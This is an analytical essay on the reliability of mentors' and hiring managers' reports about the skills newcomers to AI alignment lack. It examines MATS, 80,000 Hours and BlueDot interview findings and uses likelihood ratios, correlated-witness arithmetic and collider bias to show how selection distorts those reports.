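# How far to trust mentors' and hiring managers' reports of what newcomers to AI alignment lack

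## What do mentors and hiring managers say newcomers lack, and whom have they seen?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their makers intend. AI safety is a broader term that also covers testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and misuse, and working on law and policy. Many people in these fields started out in another one. According to its advice to applicants, MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, takes undergraduates, doctoral students, engineers from industry and policy professionals who want to change direction.

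A newcomer is anyone looking for a first fellowship or job in AI alignment or AI safety, even a physics professor with twenty years of publications. Newcomers usually move from courses to fellowships to jobs, though many skip a step. A newcomer might begin with a free 30-hour introduction from the training organisation BlueDot, go on to a technical bootcamp, and then apply for a fellowship, typically about three months of full-time work on a research project. The employers are AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, government bodies, think tanks and many small non-profits.

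Mentors are researchers who supervise a newcomer's project, usually within a fellowship. Hiring managers decide, or largely decide, whom an organisation hires for a role. The two groups overlap. For summer 2026, MATS recruited mentors from Anthropic and Redwood Research, among others, and fellows in its largest group of projects often find long-term jobs at those two organisations. Course designers, fellowship staff and career advisers regularly ask both groups what newcomers lack, and base their curricula and advice on the answers.

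### Gaps and shortages

"Newcomers lack research skills" can describe a skill gap, where people already in a role or programme have too little of a skill, or a skill shortage, where an organisation struggles to fill a role because too few applicants have the skill.

Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests what new AI models can do, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that a shortage of people, not money, limited its growth. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, METR was offering up to $503,000 a year and had a staff of 35. Barnes was complaining about the people METR could not find, so her complaint is not evidence of weaknesses in the staff it had.

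There can also be a gap without a shortage. A fellowship can fill every place and still have mentors who think half the fellows choose their questions badly. An organisation can close a gap among its own staff by training them, but to end a shortage it has to attract other people or wait for someone else to train them. Writers on the subject often use "gap" for both, so readers have to work out from the context which one an interviewee meant.

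### The testimony

Most of the public testimony comes from four rounds of questioning. MATS ran the first in the winter and spring of 2024, when yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews of 30 to 120 minutes for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. They spoke to senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts, and promised them all anonymity. They published a "distilled consensus" and did not report how many people held each view. They said they wanted to influence where new researchers and programme organisers put their effort.

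They sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and let each result guide the next. Connectors do original conceptual work that links theory to experiment. Amplifiers know enough to follow the research, but their strength is managing people and projects. Safety teams at the large AI companies wanted Iterators most, and so did organisations with fewer than ten staff. Organisations of ten to thirty people put Amplifiers first, because the founders could no longer manage everybody themselves. Hardly anyone wanted more Connectors unless they had a strong record, although many applicants to MATS hoped to become Connectors. Almost every role at the large companies also required very good software engineering, and the interviewers wrote that many developers "risk drowning" in such large codebases.

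Some interviewees who were trying to hire an Amplifier with research vision also thought that vision and taste were anticorrelated with collaborative skills such as willingness to compromise, meaning that people with more of one tend to have less of the other. This was their impression of the people they had come across, who were hardly a random sample, and they had not calculated a correlation.

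MATS repeated the exercise in the fourth quarter of 2025. John Teichman conducted and analysed all 23 interviews and wrote the report, which MATS published as *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*. He interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly on the technical side, with a smaller number from governance (policy and regulation). He describes the report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

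The main finding is that organisations have too few senior researchers who can supervise others, so they hire people who need almost no supervision. Of the skills candidates need, Teichman calls research taste perhaps the most essential and the hardest to cultivate. Research taste is the ability to choose promising questions, scope them and set priorities without constant guidance. Technical teams also wanted people who can navigate a large production codebase (the software a company runs on) and coordinate across teams. In governance, candidates mainly lacked direct experience of government. Interviewees said that many technically strong candidates do not know which agencies exist or how officials make policy in practice, and that they cannot learn this from reading alone.

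For *Survey results*, a September 2025 newsletter from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd surveyed 38 people running organisations that work on making advanced AI go well. Barnes (2025) reposted the same text as *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, a headline that calls them hiring managers instead. The head of a small organisation probably does decide whom it hires, but the head of a large one may never meet the applicants.

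Barnes and Todd asked which qualities were hardest to find in applicants. Four profiles stood out: people who could be great chiefs of staff (the newsletter's nearest general term is organisation-building skills), people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the AI field. Research taste is not on the list, possibly because the survey covered the whole field and not mainly its technical side.

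For its undated post *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot spoke to "10+" hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications, all at organisations with fewer than 50 staff. According to the post, people who can own and lead work independently and who care deeply about the risks of AI are scarce. It describes four composite examples of such people, meant only as illustrations, including a research lead with publications and a strong professional network, and a policy lead who has worked directly with government. The post ends by recommending BlueDot's own course.

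### Where the witnesses disagree

Teichman reports that organisations want experienced researchers who can set their own agenda, while the 80,000 Hours newsletter is much more encouraging: "You don't need 10+ years or a niche skill set". The conflict is partly explained by the roles they cover. Several of the 80,000 Hours respondents thought that talent, or one to three years of building a relevant skill, could be enough when combined with a course or fellowship, but they made an exception for technical AI research, the subject of most of Teichman's interviews. BlueDot also separates independence from years of experience. Its hiring managers would accept a few impressive projects in place of a long career, provided the person could "hit the ground running". Someone three years out of university who has finished two hard projects alone might meet the standards described in all three sources,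 at least for some roles.

On 17 June 2026, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 advertised roles at eight organisations. About 6 percent were open to people early in their careers, and 46 percent had an explicitly senior title. That fits Teichman's picture better than the newsletter's, though 6 percent of 69 is only about four jobs. The count also classed a role as early-career only if it had a title such as "intern" or "fellow", or a stated minimum of two years' experience or less. This excluded jobs with a three-year minimum, even though three years is within the range that the newsletter calls plenty for policy work.

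A second dispute is about managers. In a comment on the 2024 post, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that the team regarded managers as its most important hire, ahead of any Iterator. One of the interviewers replied that a single manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a team can badly need one manager and still need more Iterators than managers. Both can be right, because an organisation's "greatest need" can mean either the single most important hire or the kind of person it would hire most of, and a ranking without numbers doesn't show which is meant.

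In 2024 few organisations wanted Connectors. By late 2025 most of the technical organisations that Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the routine running of experiments. The definition had also changed, from someone who links theory with experiment to, in Teichman's account, someone who creates entirely new research paradigms. When a reader asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 findings held up, MATS replied that nobody had specifically done so.

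In the second half of 2026, there seem to have been individual statements and recruiting notices but no new round of interviews. The most interesting is a notice from Anthropic inviting professors, technical founders and senior engineers to a paid residency of six weeks to six months. Anthropic argues that as models improve, AI research comes to depend most on the ability to set an agenda and judge which problems are worth the effort. This is close to what Teichman calls research taste. But Anthropic adds that senior people in quantitative fields often have this ability already and mainly need to understand current AI. The residency does not require a background in machine learning.

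yams and colleagues had come to nearly the opposite view in 2024. They thought it almost impossible to hire Connectors from outside the field, since people learn to reason about AI safety by spending a long time reasoning about AI safety. If Anthropic is right, some of the missing research taste is sitting in physics and mathematics departments, and the field's problem is partly one of recruitment. The residency closed to applications only on 22 November 2026, so its results are still to come. MATS has moved in a similar direction: for its winter 2027 cohort it welcomed technical researchers with no machine-learning experience who could show strong reasoning and research potential.

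### Whom the witnesses have seen

All of these people were generalising from the newcomers they had met, who were only a few of those who tried to get in. The most detailed figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026. It covers MATS cohorts 6.0 to 10.0, the last of which is summer 2026.

About 2,200 people applied for that summer. In Stage 1 they described their background and motivation and chose one or more broad tracks, such as empirical research or policy. A large language model then screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. In Stage 2 a language model scored the remaining applications against rubrics. For the empirical track, by far the largest, MATS combined the results into a composite score weighted 50 percent on research skills, 35 percent on technical execution and 15 percent on soft skills. The highest scorers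 went on to Stage 3, where they applied to particular streams, which are research agendas with one or more mentors each. The streams reviewed and ranked applicants only at this stage. MATS made about 120 offers and put roughly 63 more people on a waiting list.

*A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, one of the 31 analyses, starts from 2,203 applicants, excluding duplicates. Streams invited 519 of them to an interview or a work test (a set task resembling the job) or showed interest in some other way, and ranked 189. So more than three quarters of the applicants got no further than a written file, and no mentor would have opened many of those files.

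Even the mentors who took part each saw few newcomers. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors that summer, a little over one fellow per mentor, though many mentors share projects. Fellows could expect at least an hour a week with their mentor for 10 to 12 weeks. That is enough time for a mentor to know one person's work well, but it is weak evidence about newcomers in general unless the mentor has mentored many times.

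Mentors in earlier years saw more of the applicant pool, though not necessarily more of the fellows. *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* records that in cohorts 7.0 and 8.0 each stream reviewed its own applications from the start. Cohort 9.0 added a partial central review, cohort 10.0 fully centralised the early stages, and central screening has continued since. For winter 2027, MATS gave empirical applicants standardised tests of research taste and technical skill before any mentor reviewed them. A mentor who finds recent applicants stronger than those of 2024 may only be seeing the effect of this screening.

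The 2,200 were an unusual group. MATS advises applicants to first complete research programmes and bootcamps, publish their work and collect credible references, and it expects them to already know the main arguments about AI risk. People who could not afford the preparation, or who read the advice and gave up, are not among the 2,200.

No comparable funnel is public for hiring managers, but Teichman's interviews give some idea of how candidates reach them. Organisations placed the most trust in having worked with the person directly, or in a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgment they knew. They gave less weight to interviews, credentials and even publications. A hiring manager who chooses this way learns most about newcomers who have already found a well-known researcher to work with.

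### Where the 2026 figures come from

*MATS fellow selection* needs to be read with some care. It has no named author, it is not on MATS's website, and MATS does not appear to have published it or commented on it. Its stated sources are application records from five cohorts, mentors' scores for fellows, reviews of fellows' work, alumni publications and a 2025 alumni survey. The mentors' scores cover 370 fellows in cohorts 6.0 to 9.0 and none in 10.0. An AI agent probably did some of the work, because the technical notes mention a file called "CLAUDE.md" and rules in "project memory", which are features of Anthropic's AI coding tools. One of the notes, in *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, describes a software fault that had emptied the column showing which applicants the streams ranked, and that was repaired before the main run.

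The Stage 3 counts are also inconsistent. The summary gives about 600 people, while A1 gives 791 from the empirical track alone. *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* explains much of the difference. Some applicants reached Stage 3 through special pathways: 133 because a language model had matched them to a stream, 14 because they scored highly on a coding test, and up to 14 more because they had trained with one of the mentors. Adding them brings the total to about 760, and the imprecision of "about 600" may account for the rest.

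A second mismatch is harder to explain. According to the text of A1, applicants in the lower three fifths by composite score "essentially never" reached Stage 3. But the table beside it shows that 16, 30 and 31 percent of those three groups did, which is around 260 people, or a third of the 791. The side routes can account for at most about 160 of them. Since applicants could choose several tracks, perhaps the others had a weak empirical score and got through on a different track, such as policy. If this guess is correct, the pool that mentors saw was more mixed than "the top 600" suggests.

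The chronology is also slightly off. According to the notes of 10 May, the 10.0 programme had "just started", but MATS's own page gives a June start. The summary's opening describes 10.0 as the first cohort with a central review, but its findings mention a partial one in 9.0.

None of this suggests fabrication. The records are too detailed to have come from outside MATS, and they broadly agree with what MATS has made public. They show 120 offers from 2,203 applicants, or 5.4 percent, which is within the 4 to 7 percent that MATS quotes to applicants. It is sensible to treat the counts as MATS's own data, probably with small errors, and the commentary as the opinion of an unnamed analyst.

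### Four claims in one sentence

When an interviewee says that newcomers lack research taste, the sentence can carry any of these claims:

1. The interviewee's organisation wants people with research taste.
2. The people who apply to that organisation have too little of it.
3. Newcomers in general have too little of it.
4. A course or fellowship could supply it.

Interviewees are well placed to say what their own organisation wants. Job advertisements offer a way to check this without asking them, since employers list what they want there. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* uses three years of listings from the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026, to see which skills organisations look for.

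To know what applicants lack, a person must have seen them and judged them correctly. Hiring managers have at least seen their own applicants, but judging them is harder. The people MATS interviewed in 2025 said that three months of a fellowship is often too short to tell a truly independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Some of the applicants they turned away for lack of independence may have had it but been unable to prove it.

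Nobody in the four interview rounds was well placed to speak for newcomers in general. The interviewers questioned people who run, fund or staff organisations, and did not test a sample of newcomers. They had no view of most applicants MATS had rejected, or of people who never applied.

The claim about training needs yet another kind of evidence, a comparison between people who took the training and similar people who did not. Interviewees in 2025 proposed remedies such as letting fellows practise on large shared codebases or placing them in congressional offices. These may well be good ideas, but a short programme may be unable to teach a skill even if it is scarce and valuable. In 2024, when the main part of the fellowship lasted ten weeks, yams and colleagues found it more reliable to select applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a very fast learner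 from scratch.

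## How much can a few dozen interviews show?

What an interviewee says is evidence for a claim only if they would be more likely to say it when the claim is true than when it is false. The bigger this difference, the more the statement should change a listener's mind.

Suppose a mentor would complain that newcomers to AI alignment lack research taste with probability 0.9 if they had less of it than beginners in other kinds of research, and with probability 0.6 if they had no less. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, so someone who hears the complaint should multiply their odds that alignment newcomers are worse by 1.5. If they started at even odds, they should now have odds of 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 percent. These inputs are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how often mentors complain about ordinary beginners.

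A figure like 0.6 is plausible, though. Choosing good questions is one of the last things researchers learn, so beginners in any field will look weak at it beside their supervisors. "Poor research taste" is also an easy explanation when a project fails and nobody knows why.

Unusual complaints can be better evidence than common ones. Some heads of organisations told 80,000 Hours that Mandarin speakers were hard to find. Perhaps only 30 percent of employers would mention this if it were true, but just 3 percent would if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so one such report would raise a belief of 50 percent to 91 percent.

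A mentor's failure to complain is also evidence. With the first pair of numbers, the chance that a mentor does not complain is 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, so one silence lowers a belief of 50 percent to 20 percent. It takes more than three complaints to offset that. If 23 mentors answered independently, their answers would support the claim only if at least 18 complained, and a bare majority of 12 would be strong evidence against it. This assumes that the interviewer asks everyone the question directly. In a loose conversation people mention whatever comes to mind, so silence means much less. MATS did not publish the questions or the counts that a reader would need to do this calculation for its interviews.

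### Small numbers and shared opinions

Suppose 12 of the 23 people whom Teichman interviewed for MATS in 2025, or 52 percent, had named research taste as a gap. (This count is invented too.) If the 23 were a random sample from a large group of similar people, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the share of the whole group who would name it would run from about 33 to 71 percent. The interval, described in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, contains every true share within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. So we couldn't tell from the 23 interviews whether a third of the field held this opinion or two thirds did.

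Even this is too generous if the interviewees got their opinions from each other. Let v be the variance of one witness's answer and r the average correlation between the errors of any two witnesses. At r = 0, one witness's error tells you nothing about another's, and at r = 1 they all make the same error. The average of n independent answers has variance v/n. For correlated answers the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting this equal to the variance from a smaller number of independent witnesses gives the effective number:

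n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 23 witnesses and r = 0.3, the effective number is 23/7.6, or about three. More interviews hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. All four rounds of interviews and surveys together, around 100 people, would count as only 3.3. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit for a large group of equally correlated experts. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper bounds "remarkably low".

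Statisticians who work with complex surveys already put an effective sample size into the Wilson formula, as *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* explains. Doing the same for 12 answers out of 23 gives:

| Correlation r | Effective number of witnesses | Ceiling, however many interviews | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | none | 33–71% |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 10 | 22–81% |
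| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 14–88% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 10–92% |

Nobody knows the real value of r. It can't be inferred from agreement alone, since witnesses will also agree if they have all noticed the same true thing. But there are good reasons to think it is well above zero. In an interview with Jacob Haimes for the podcast *Into AI Safety*, Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, described a "chain of trust" in which about 30 expert advisers help MATS choose mentors, who then choose fellows. Kidd built the adviser committee from the experts whom Coefficient Giving, a major funder of the field, consulted or would consult about grants. Haimes found this worrying, and Kidd replied that MATS had picked its mentors without asking the funder for at least two and a half years. That is a fair answer about control, but it does not make the opinions independent, because the funder and MATS may still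 be asking the same people.

Hiring managers also rely heavily on references from colleagues they trust. If a mentor tells a hiring manager that a fellow has poor research taste, and an interviewer then talks to both, the interviewer will record one observation as two. People in the field share offices in Berkeley and London, where, Kidd said, they trade knowledge that never gets published. This may make each of them better informed, but *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) notes that people who can see each other's predictions make more similar ones, and that the crowd can become less accurate.

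The figure of three witnesses describes only the variance of an average. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows that the accuracy of a majority depends on how the answers are connected. In its example, there is a probability r that everyone copies a single opinion; otherwise, everyone judges independently. If each witness is right 60 percent of the time and r is 0.3, a majority of 23 will be right about 77 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for a majority of three independent witnesses. Other patterns of influence give other results, and we can't tell which pattern applies to AI safety without the individual answers.

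### The small-field reply

One defence of the interviews is that the field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 45 organisations doing non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, with the equivalent of 489 full-time staff. An interviewer could talk to the heads of all 45 organisations. The interval of 33 to 71 percent assumes that 23 people are a negligible part of the population. If the interviewer talks to the heads of a random 23 of the 45 organisations, the standard error is multiplied by √(22/44), or about 0.71, and it falls to zero if they interview all 45.

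This is a good reply if the question is what current employers want. Shared opinions are also less of a problem for that question. If 20 employers all want research taste because they copied the idea from each other, they still want it, and job applicants have to deal with that.

Kidd eventually limited the 2024 findings to roughly this claim. MATS had also posted the report by yams and colleagues on the forum LessWrong as *Talent needs in technical AI safety*. A reader objected that it confused the help that people now working in the field could use with what it would take to solve alignment. Kidd answered that "talent needs" meant existing jobs and funding that could use talent, and that the report made no claim about which jobs ought to exist. Another reader said the title was still misleading, and MATS changed it to refer to the needs of safety *teams*.

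The reply does not work for a claim about newcomers, who are a different and much larger population. MATS alone had 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. An employer's opinion of newcomers depends on which ones that employer happened to meet, and interviewing every employer would not make them a fair sample.

It also doesn't cover organisations that nobody has founded yet. On another forum, a reader of the 2024 report wrote that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is "a bit like asking a company how many CEOs they want". One of the authors replied that they had deliberately said little about founding new organisations. The comparison is apt, because yams and colleagues report that most small labs form around one Connector's vision. A founder who already has a full research agenda will probably turn down a second agenda-setter whether the field has plenty of good agendas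 or none. The founder's answer is therefore very weak evidence about whether the field needs more Connectors, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Kidd told Haimes that the heads of labs he considered typical Connectors needed people to carry out the ideas they already had, not more ideas. His conclusion, "So if they're right, then we're doing the right thing," depends on whether the lab heads are right.

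### From answers to findings

For the 2025 interviews, MATS used its own understanding of the field to choose organisations from each of several categories: funders, think tanks, AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety firms and government bodies. This method, which qualitative researchers call purposive sampling, is a sensible way to hear a range of views. But it doesn't provide an estimate of how common each view is, because the mix of interviewees depends on whom MATS thought to ask.

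Another interview study, *New talent is coming to AI safety*, describes its sample more openly. It drew on 18 interviews with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and people who work on recruiting or training. Most of the 18 had come forward after an earlier article in the same series. The sample isn't random either, but readers can see who is over-represented and why.

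Anonymity probably made the 2024 interviewees franker. Kidd told Haimes that people in the field sometimes keep honest beliefs out of print because they would look bad. But anonymity also prevents outsiders from finding out how many interviewees worked at the same organisation, or how many took part in both rounds. It is a weak reason to leave out the counts, since a figure such as "fourteen of 31 interviewees" identifies nobody. It is a better reason to withhold a breakdown by type of employer, because only a handful of AI companies have large safety teams and readers might guess who said what.

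Without counts, readers have to trust the writers' summary, and in one case the 2024 report's summary goes further than the answers. Funders told yams and colleagues that they would like more proposals on existing research directions and fewer on speculative new ones. The writers inferred that funders would also prefer independent researchers to think like Iterators. The body of the report introduces this inference with "This leads us to believe", while the summary table simply ranks Iterators above Connectors for independent research. The inference is reasonable, but the table doesn't distinguish it from rankings based on what employers said directly.

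The wording of questions also affects the answers. In one interview that yams and colleagues quote, the interviewer asked, "Could your org benefit from another 'big ideas' guy?" The interviewee replied that the ideas would have to be really good, because there were many "idea guys" who didn't have such ideas. That wording seems unlikely to get an enthusiastic yes. The answer might have been more positive if the interviewer had asked about "a researcher who can start a new agenda".

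Teichman handled the 2025 interviews alone, and an interviewer who expects to hear about research taste may ask more follow-up questions about it, remember those answers better and give them more space. The usual safeguard is to have a second person classify the transcripts separately and compare the results. MATS does not report doing this, though other staff did review the draft. Kidd edited both reports, and both use the same three types of researcher, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated teams would be.

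In 2024, yams and colleagues ranked Iterators above Amplifiers, the type that includes managers, for safety teams at the large AI companies. They defined the sign between the two as "are prioritized over". A member of Anthropic's interpretability team in effect tested this finding by commenting that management was the team's most important hire, and quoted a public update from April 2024 in which the team said that a lack of managers was likely to limit its growth. A co-author agreed, but defended the ranking as a guide to how many people of each type MATS should train.

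That is probably good advice for MATS, but it is not what "prioritized" suggests, and a ranking whose meaning can shift like this is hard to contradict. The author had also promised anonymity, so the report could not say much about any one organisation. Elsewhere in the comments, an author wrote that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. The report does not include those figures, which would have addressed the Anthropic commenter's point in advance.

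People can also overstate findings when they repeat them. yams and colleagues describe their 31 interviews as including social scientists, strategists, funders and policy experts. Some 18 months later, Kidd told Haimes that MATS had surveyed "31 leaders or hiring managers at all the major AI safety labs". It was a small slip, made off the cuff, but a listener would think the evidence on hiring was considerably stronger than it was.

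### The track record

The weaknesses in method would matter less if earlier interviews had led to accurate predictions. MATS had not specifically checked its 2024 findings, but its reply to a reader suggested that its division of researchers into three types was still sound and that the emphasis was shifting. MATS added that, judging by past experience, such predictions were right in direction.

The 2024 report by yams and colleagues mainly described one moment and contained few predictions about future demand that could prove right or wrong. They wrote that interviewees' predictions did not consistently agree, and one of them warned a reader that today's teenagers would face a different job market.

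The 2024 description has held up fairly well on Iterators. Organisations wanted them then, and Teichman found the same strong preference at the end of 2025. Connectors are harder to compare. The low demand reported in 2024 describes that time, while the higher expectations of 2025 are a forecast, so the two neither conflict with nor confirm each other. The definition also changed, so a person who reads theory papers and designs clever experiments around them would be a Connector in 2024 and perhaps only a good Iterator in 2025.

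A third topic, the shortage of research leadership, offers a better comparison. In their project, yams and colleagues set out to investigate a common claim that this shortage was the main thing holding AI safety back. They judged it "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". It applied mostly to medium-sized organisations, and even there soft skills often mattered more than deep insight. By the end of 2025, a lack of senior researchers was the main finding. The shortage may really have worsened, since the field had grown and there were many more juniors to supervise. Or a different interviewer, speaking to a different mix of organisations, may simply have heard more about it. Counts from both years would have helped to separate the two explanations.

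The forecast about Connectors can be tested at the end of 2027 if MATS settles on a definition and records what kinds of researcher organisations hire. People taking advice now will have to act on it before then. After the 2024 interviews, MATS decided to favour Iterators in its own selection, partly because they are easier to identify, train and place. Eighteen months later, organisations told Teichman that they expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years.

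### When experience makes a judge reliable

Many mentors and hiring managers have years of experience, and it would be odd to ignore it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein asked when experience produces judgment that others can trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career on the errors of experts, and Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds. They agreed on two conditions.

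First, the environment has to be regular enough that a person can observe cues with a stable relationship to what happens later. Second, the person needs a chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, because infected babies show early signs and the nurses had seen many babies and soon learned which ones were ill. Long-range political forecasters don't work under such conditions, and Kahneman and Klein cite research in which highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

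Mentoring meets these conditions for some judgments. A mentor who meets a fellow every week quickly learns whether the code runs, whether the fellow understood the last suggestion and whether a promised experiment got done. Research taste is harder to judge because it may take years to learn whether a question was worth asking. Even then, a good question can yield nothing and a poor one can lead to a useful result by luck. A mentor with one or two fellows at a time will see few completed cases. Kidd, who has followed the results of far more fellows than any single mentor, told Haimes that it was still hard to see what would have happened otherwise.

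Hiring managers seem to get worse feedback on their judgments. A manager at an organisation of 15 people may make only a few hires a year, learns slowly how they turn out, and usually learns nothing about the people the organisation rejected. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that lists personnel selectors and college admissions officers among the professions in which experienced people perform poorly.

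As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and an interview, and felt he knew each candidate well enough to predict how they would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he remained just as confident about each new case. He called this the illusion of validity. Alignment mentors have one clear advantage over him, since they watch people do the actual work for three months, but they rarely get comparable statistics on how well their assessments predict later performance.

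The work is also changing quickly. Some teams at AI companies told Teichman that AI had completely changed how they worked in three years. A hiring manager may have correctly learned in 2022 that fast coders did well, but that lesson may not help much now.

Some environments teach people the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them. A mentor could make a milder version of this mistake. If the mentor decides in the second week that a fellow has poor research taste and hands over a fully planned project, the fellow gets no practice in choosing questions. By the end of the programme the fellow will have shown no research taste, and the mentor will take this as confirmation of the early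 judgment.

Kahneman and Klein expect most professionals to be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, with no reliable inner signal of which. People's confidence depends largely on how well the evidence fits together, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can make them very confident. This is a particular danger in a field where people hear the same opinion from several friends. A mentor who says that a fellow got lost in a large codebase watched it happen and got quick feedback. The same mentor's view that the fellow will never choose good research questions deserves much less trust, even if the mentor is just as sure.

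## How does seeing only filtered applicants change the gaps that are reported?

Mentors only meet people who passed a screen, so even a mentor who judged every fellow perfectly could give a misleading account of newcomers. How misleading the account is depends mostly on what the screen measured and how strict it was.

### Skills that nobody screened for

Suppose a fellowship's work requires two skills, coding and research taste. Both are normally distributed among applicants, who fall equally far short of what the work requires in each. The skills are also independent, so you can't predict someone's taste from how well they code. The fellowship selects only on a perfectly accurate coding test and admits the top 5 percent.

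The top 5 percent of a normal distribution average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so the new fellows are about two standard deviations better than the average applicant at coding and average in taste.

Now suppose the work requires a level one standard deviation above the applicant average in both skills. Among applicants, 84 percent fall short in coding and the same share fall short in taste. Among fellows, nobody falls short in coding, but 84 percent still fall short in taste. Mentors will correctly name taste as their fellows' gap. But a course designer who concludes that newcomers lack only taste, and cuts the coding lessons, will turn out people who fail the coding test.

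In this example, mentors would complain about taste whether or not newcomers are worse at it than at coding. The complaint is therefore almost no evidence either way, however many mentors repeat it.

The assumptions are crude, but taste remains the weaker skill when two of them are loosened. If coding and taste correlate at 0.3 among applicants, the fellows average 0.62 standard deviations above the mean in taste, and about 65 percent of them still fall short. If the coding test is noisy and correlates at only 0.6 with real coding skill, the fellows' average advantage in coding falls from 2.06 standard deviations to 1.24. The result depends most on the assumption that applicants start equally short of both skills. If most applicants could already code well enough, "they can code but they lack taste" would describe the applicants too. A mentor who sees only the fellows can't tell which is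 true.

MATS's early screen seems to have done little to pick out people with research taste. Half the weight in its composite score was for research skills, and a research record probably reflects taste to some extent. But MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found almost no relation between the composite and a direct test of taste, with a rank correlation of 0.03 among 393 applicants. Applicants took that test only at Stage 3, for streams that had asked for it. Most of them had already passed a gate based on the composite, which can weaken a correlation, so the two may be more closely related among applicants in general.

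For winter 2027, MATS moved a taste test ahead of mentors' review. If screening explains much of the complaint, that cohort's mentors should complain less about taste and more about some skill that the new tests don't measure. If they complain about taste just as much, the test may measure it badly, or even the best applicants may have too little of it.

### Research vision against collaboration

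A screen can also make people who are better at one skill seem worse at another. Suppose the fellowship adds each applicant's scores for coding and taste and admits the top 5 percent on the total. Applicants who are mediocre at one skill then get in only if they are extremely good at the other, and those who are mediocre at both are rejected. If the two skills are independent, normally distributed and equally variable among applicants, they will correlate at about −0.76 among fellows, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect trade-off. This is collider bias, a false link between two traits that appears when we look only at people selected on both.

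The figure comes from looking at the sum of the two scores and the difference between them. For independent, equally variable and normally distributed skills, the sum and the difference are also independent of each other and have equal variances. Selecting on the sum leaves the variance of the difference as it was, but shrinks the variance of the sum to a fraction k of its former size. The correlation between the skills among those who get in is then

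(k − 1) / (k + 1)

For the top 5 percent, k is 0.138, which gives a correlation of −0.76. For the top half, k is 0.363 and the correlation is −0.47. Weissman (2019), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, derived the value for the top half while criticising a study of American graduate admissions. He also showed that selecting the top half turns a positive correlation negative if it was below 0.47. For the top 5 percent, the threshold is 0.76, and a correlation of 0.3 among applicants becomes −0.59 among fellows. Weissman gives the example that good long jumpers are probably good at the 110-metre race too, but the two performances are strongly negatively correlated among Olympic decathletes.

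Some of MATS's 2024 interviewees thought that people with more research vision tended to have weaker collaborative skills. The Amplifier roles they were hiring for strictly required collaboration, and their existing leadership could supply the vision, so they decided to look mainly for people with strong soft skills and some familiarity with AI safety. yams and colleagues inferred that would-be Connectors might benefit from working on their soft skills and willingness to compromise.

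Collider bias would produce the impression the interviewees have. People come to the attention of an AI safety organisation because they have impressive ideas, because colleagues enjoy working with them, or both. People for whom neither is true don't get far enough for a head of research to form an opinion of them.

Competition between employers makes the effect stronger, as *How to hire smarter than the market* (2020) shows with a toy model. Candidates who are excellent at both skills can choose among many jobs, so an ordinary employer rarely gets them. Similarly, among the houses a buyer can afford on a fixed budget, those with an extra bathroom tend to lack an extra bedroom, because houses with both cost more. Suppose the top 1 percent of candidates by total skill go to richer employers or found their own organisations, and a growing organisation meets only the next 4 percent. Two skills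 that are independent overall will then correlate at −0.93 among the people it meets.

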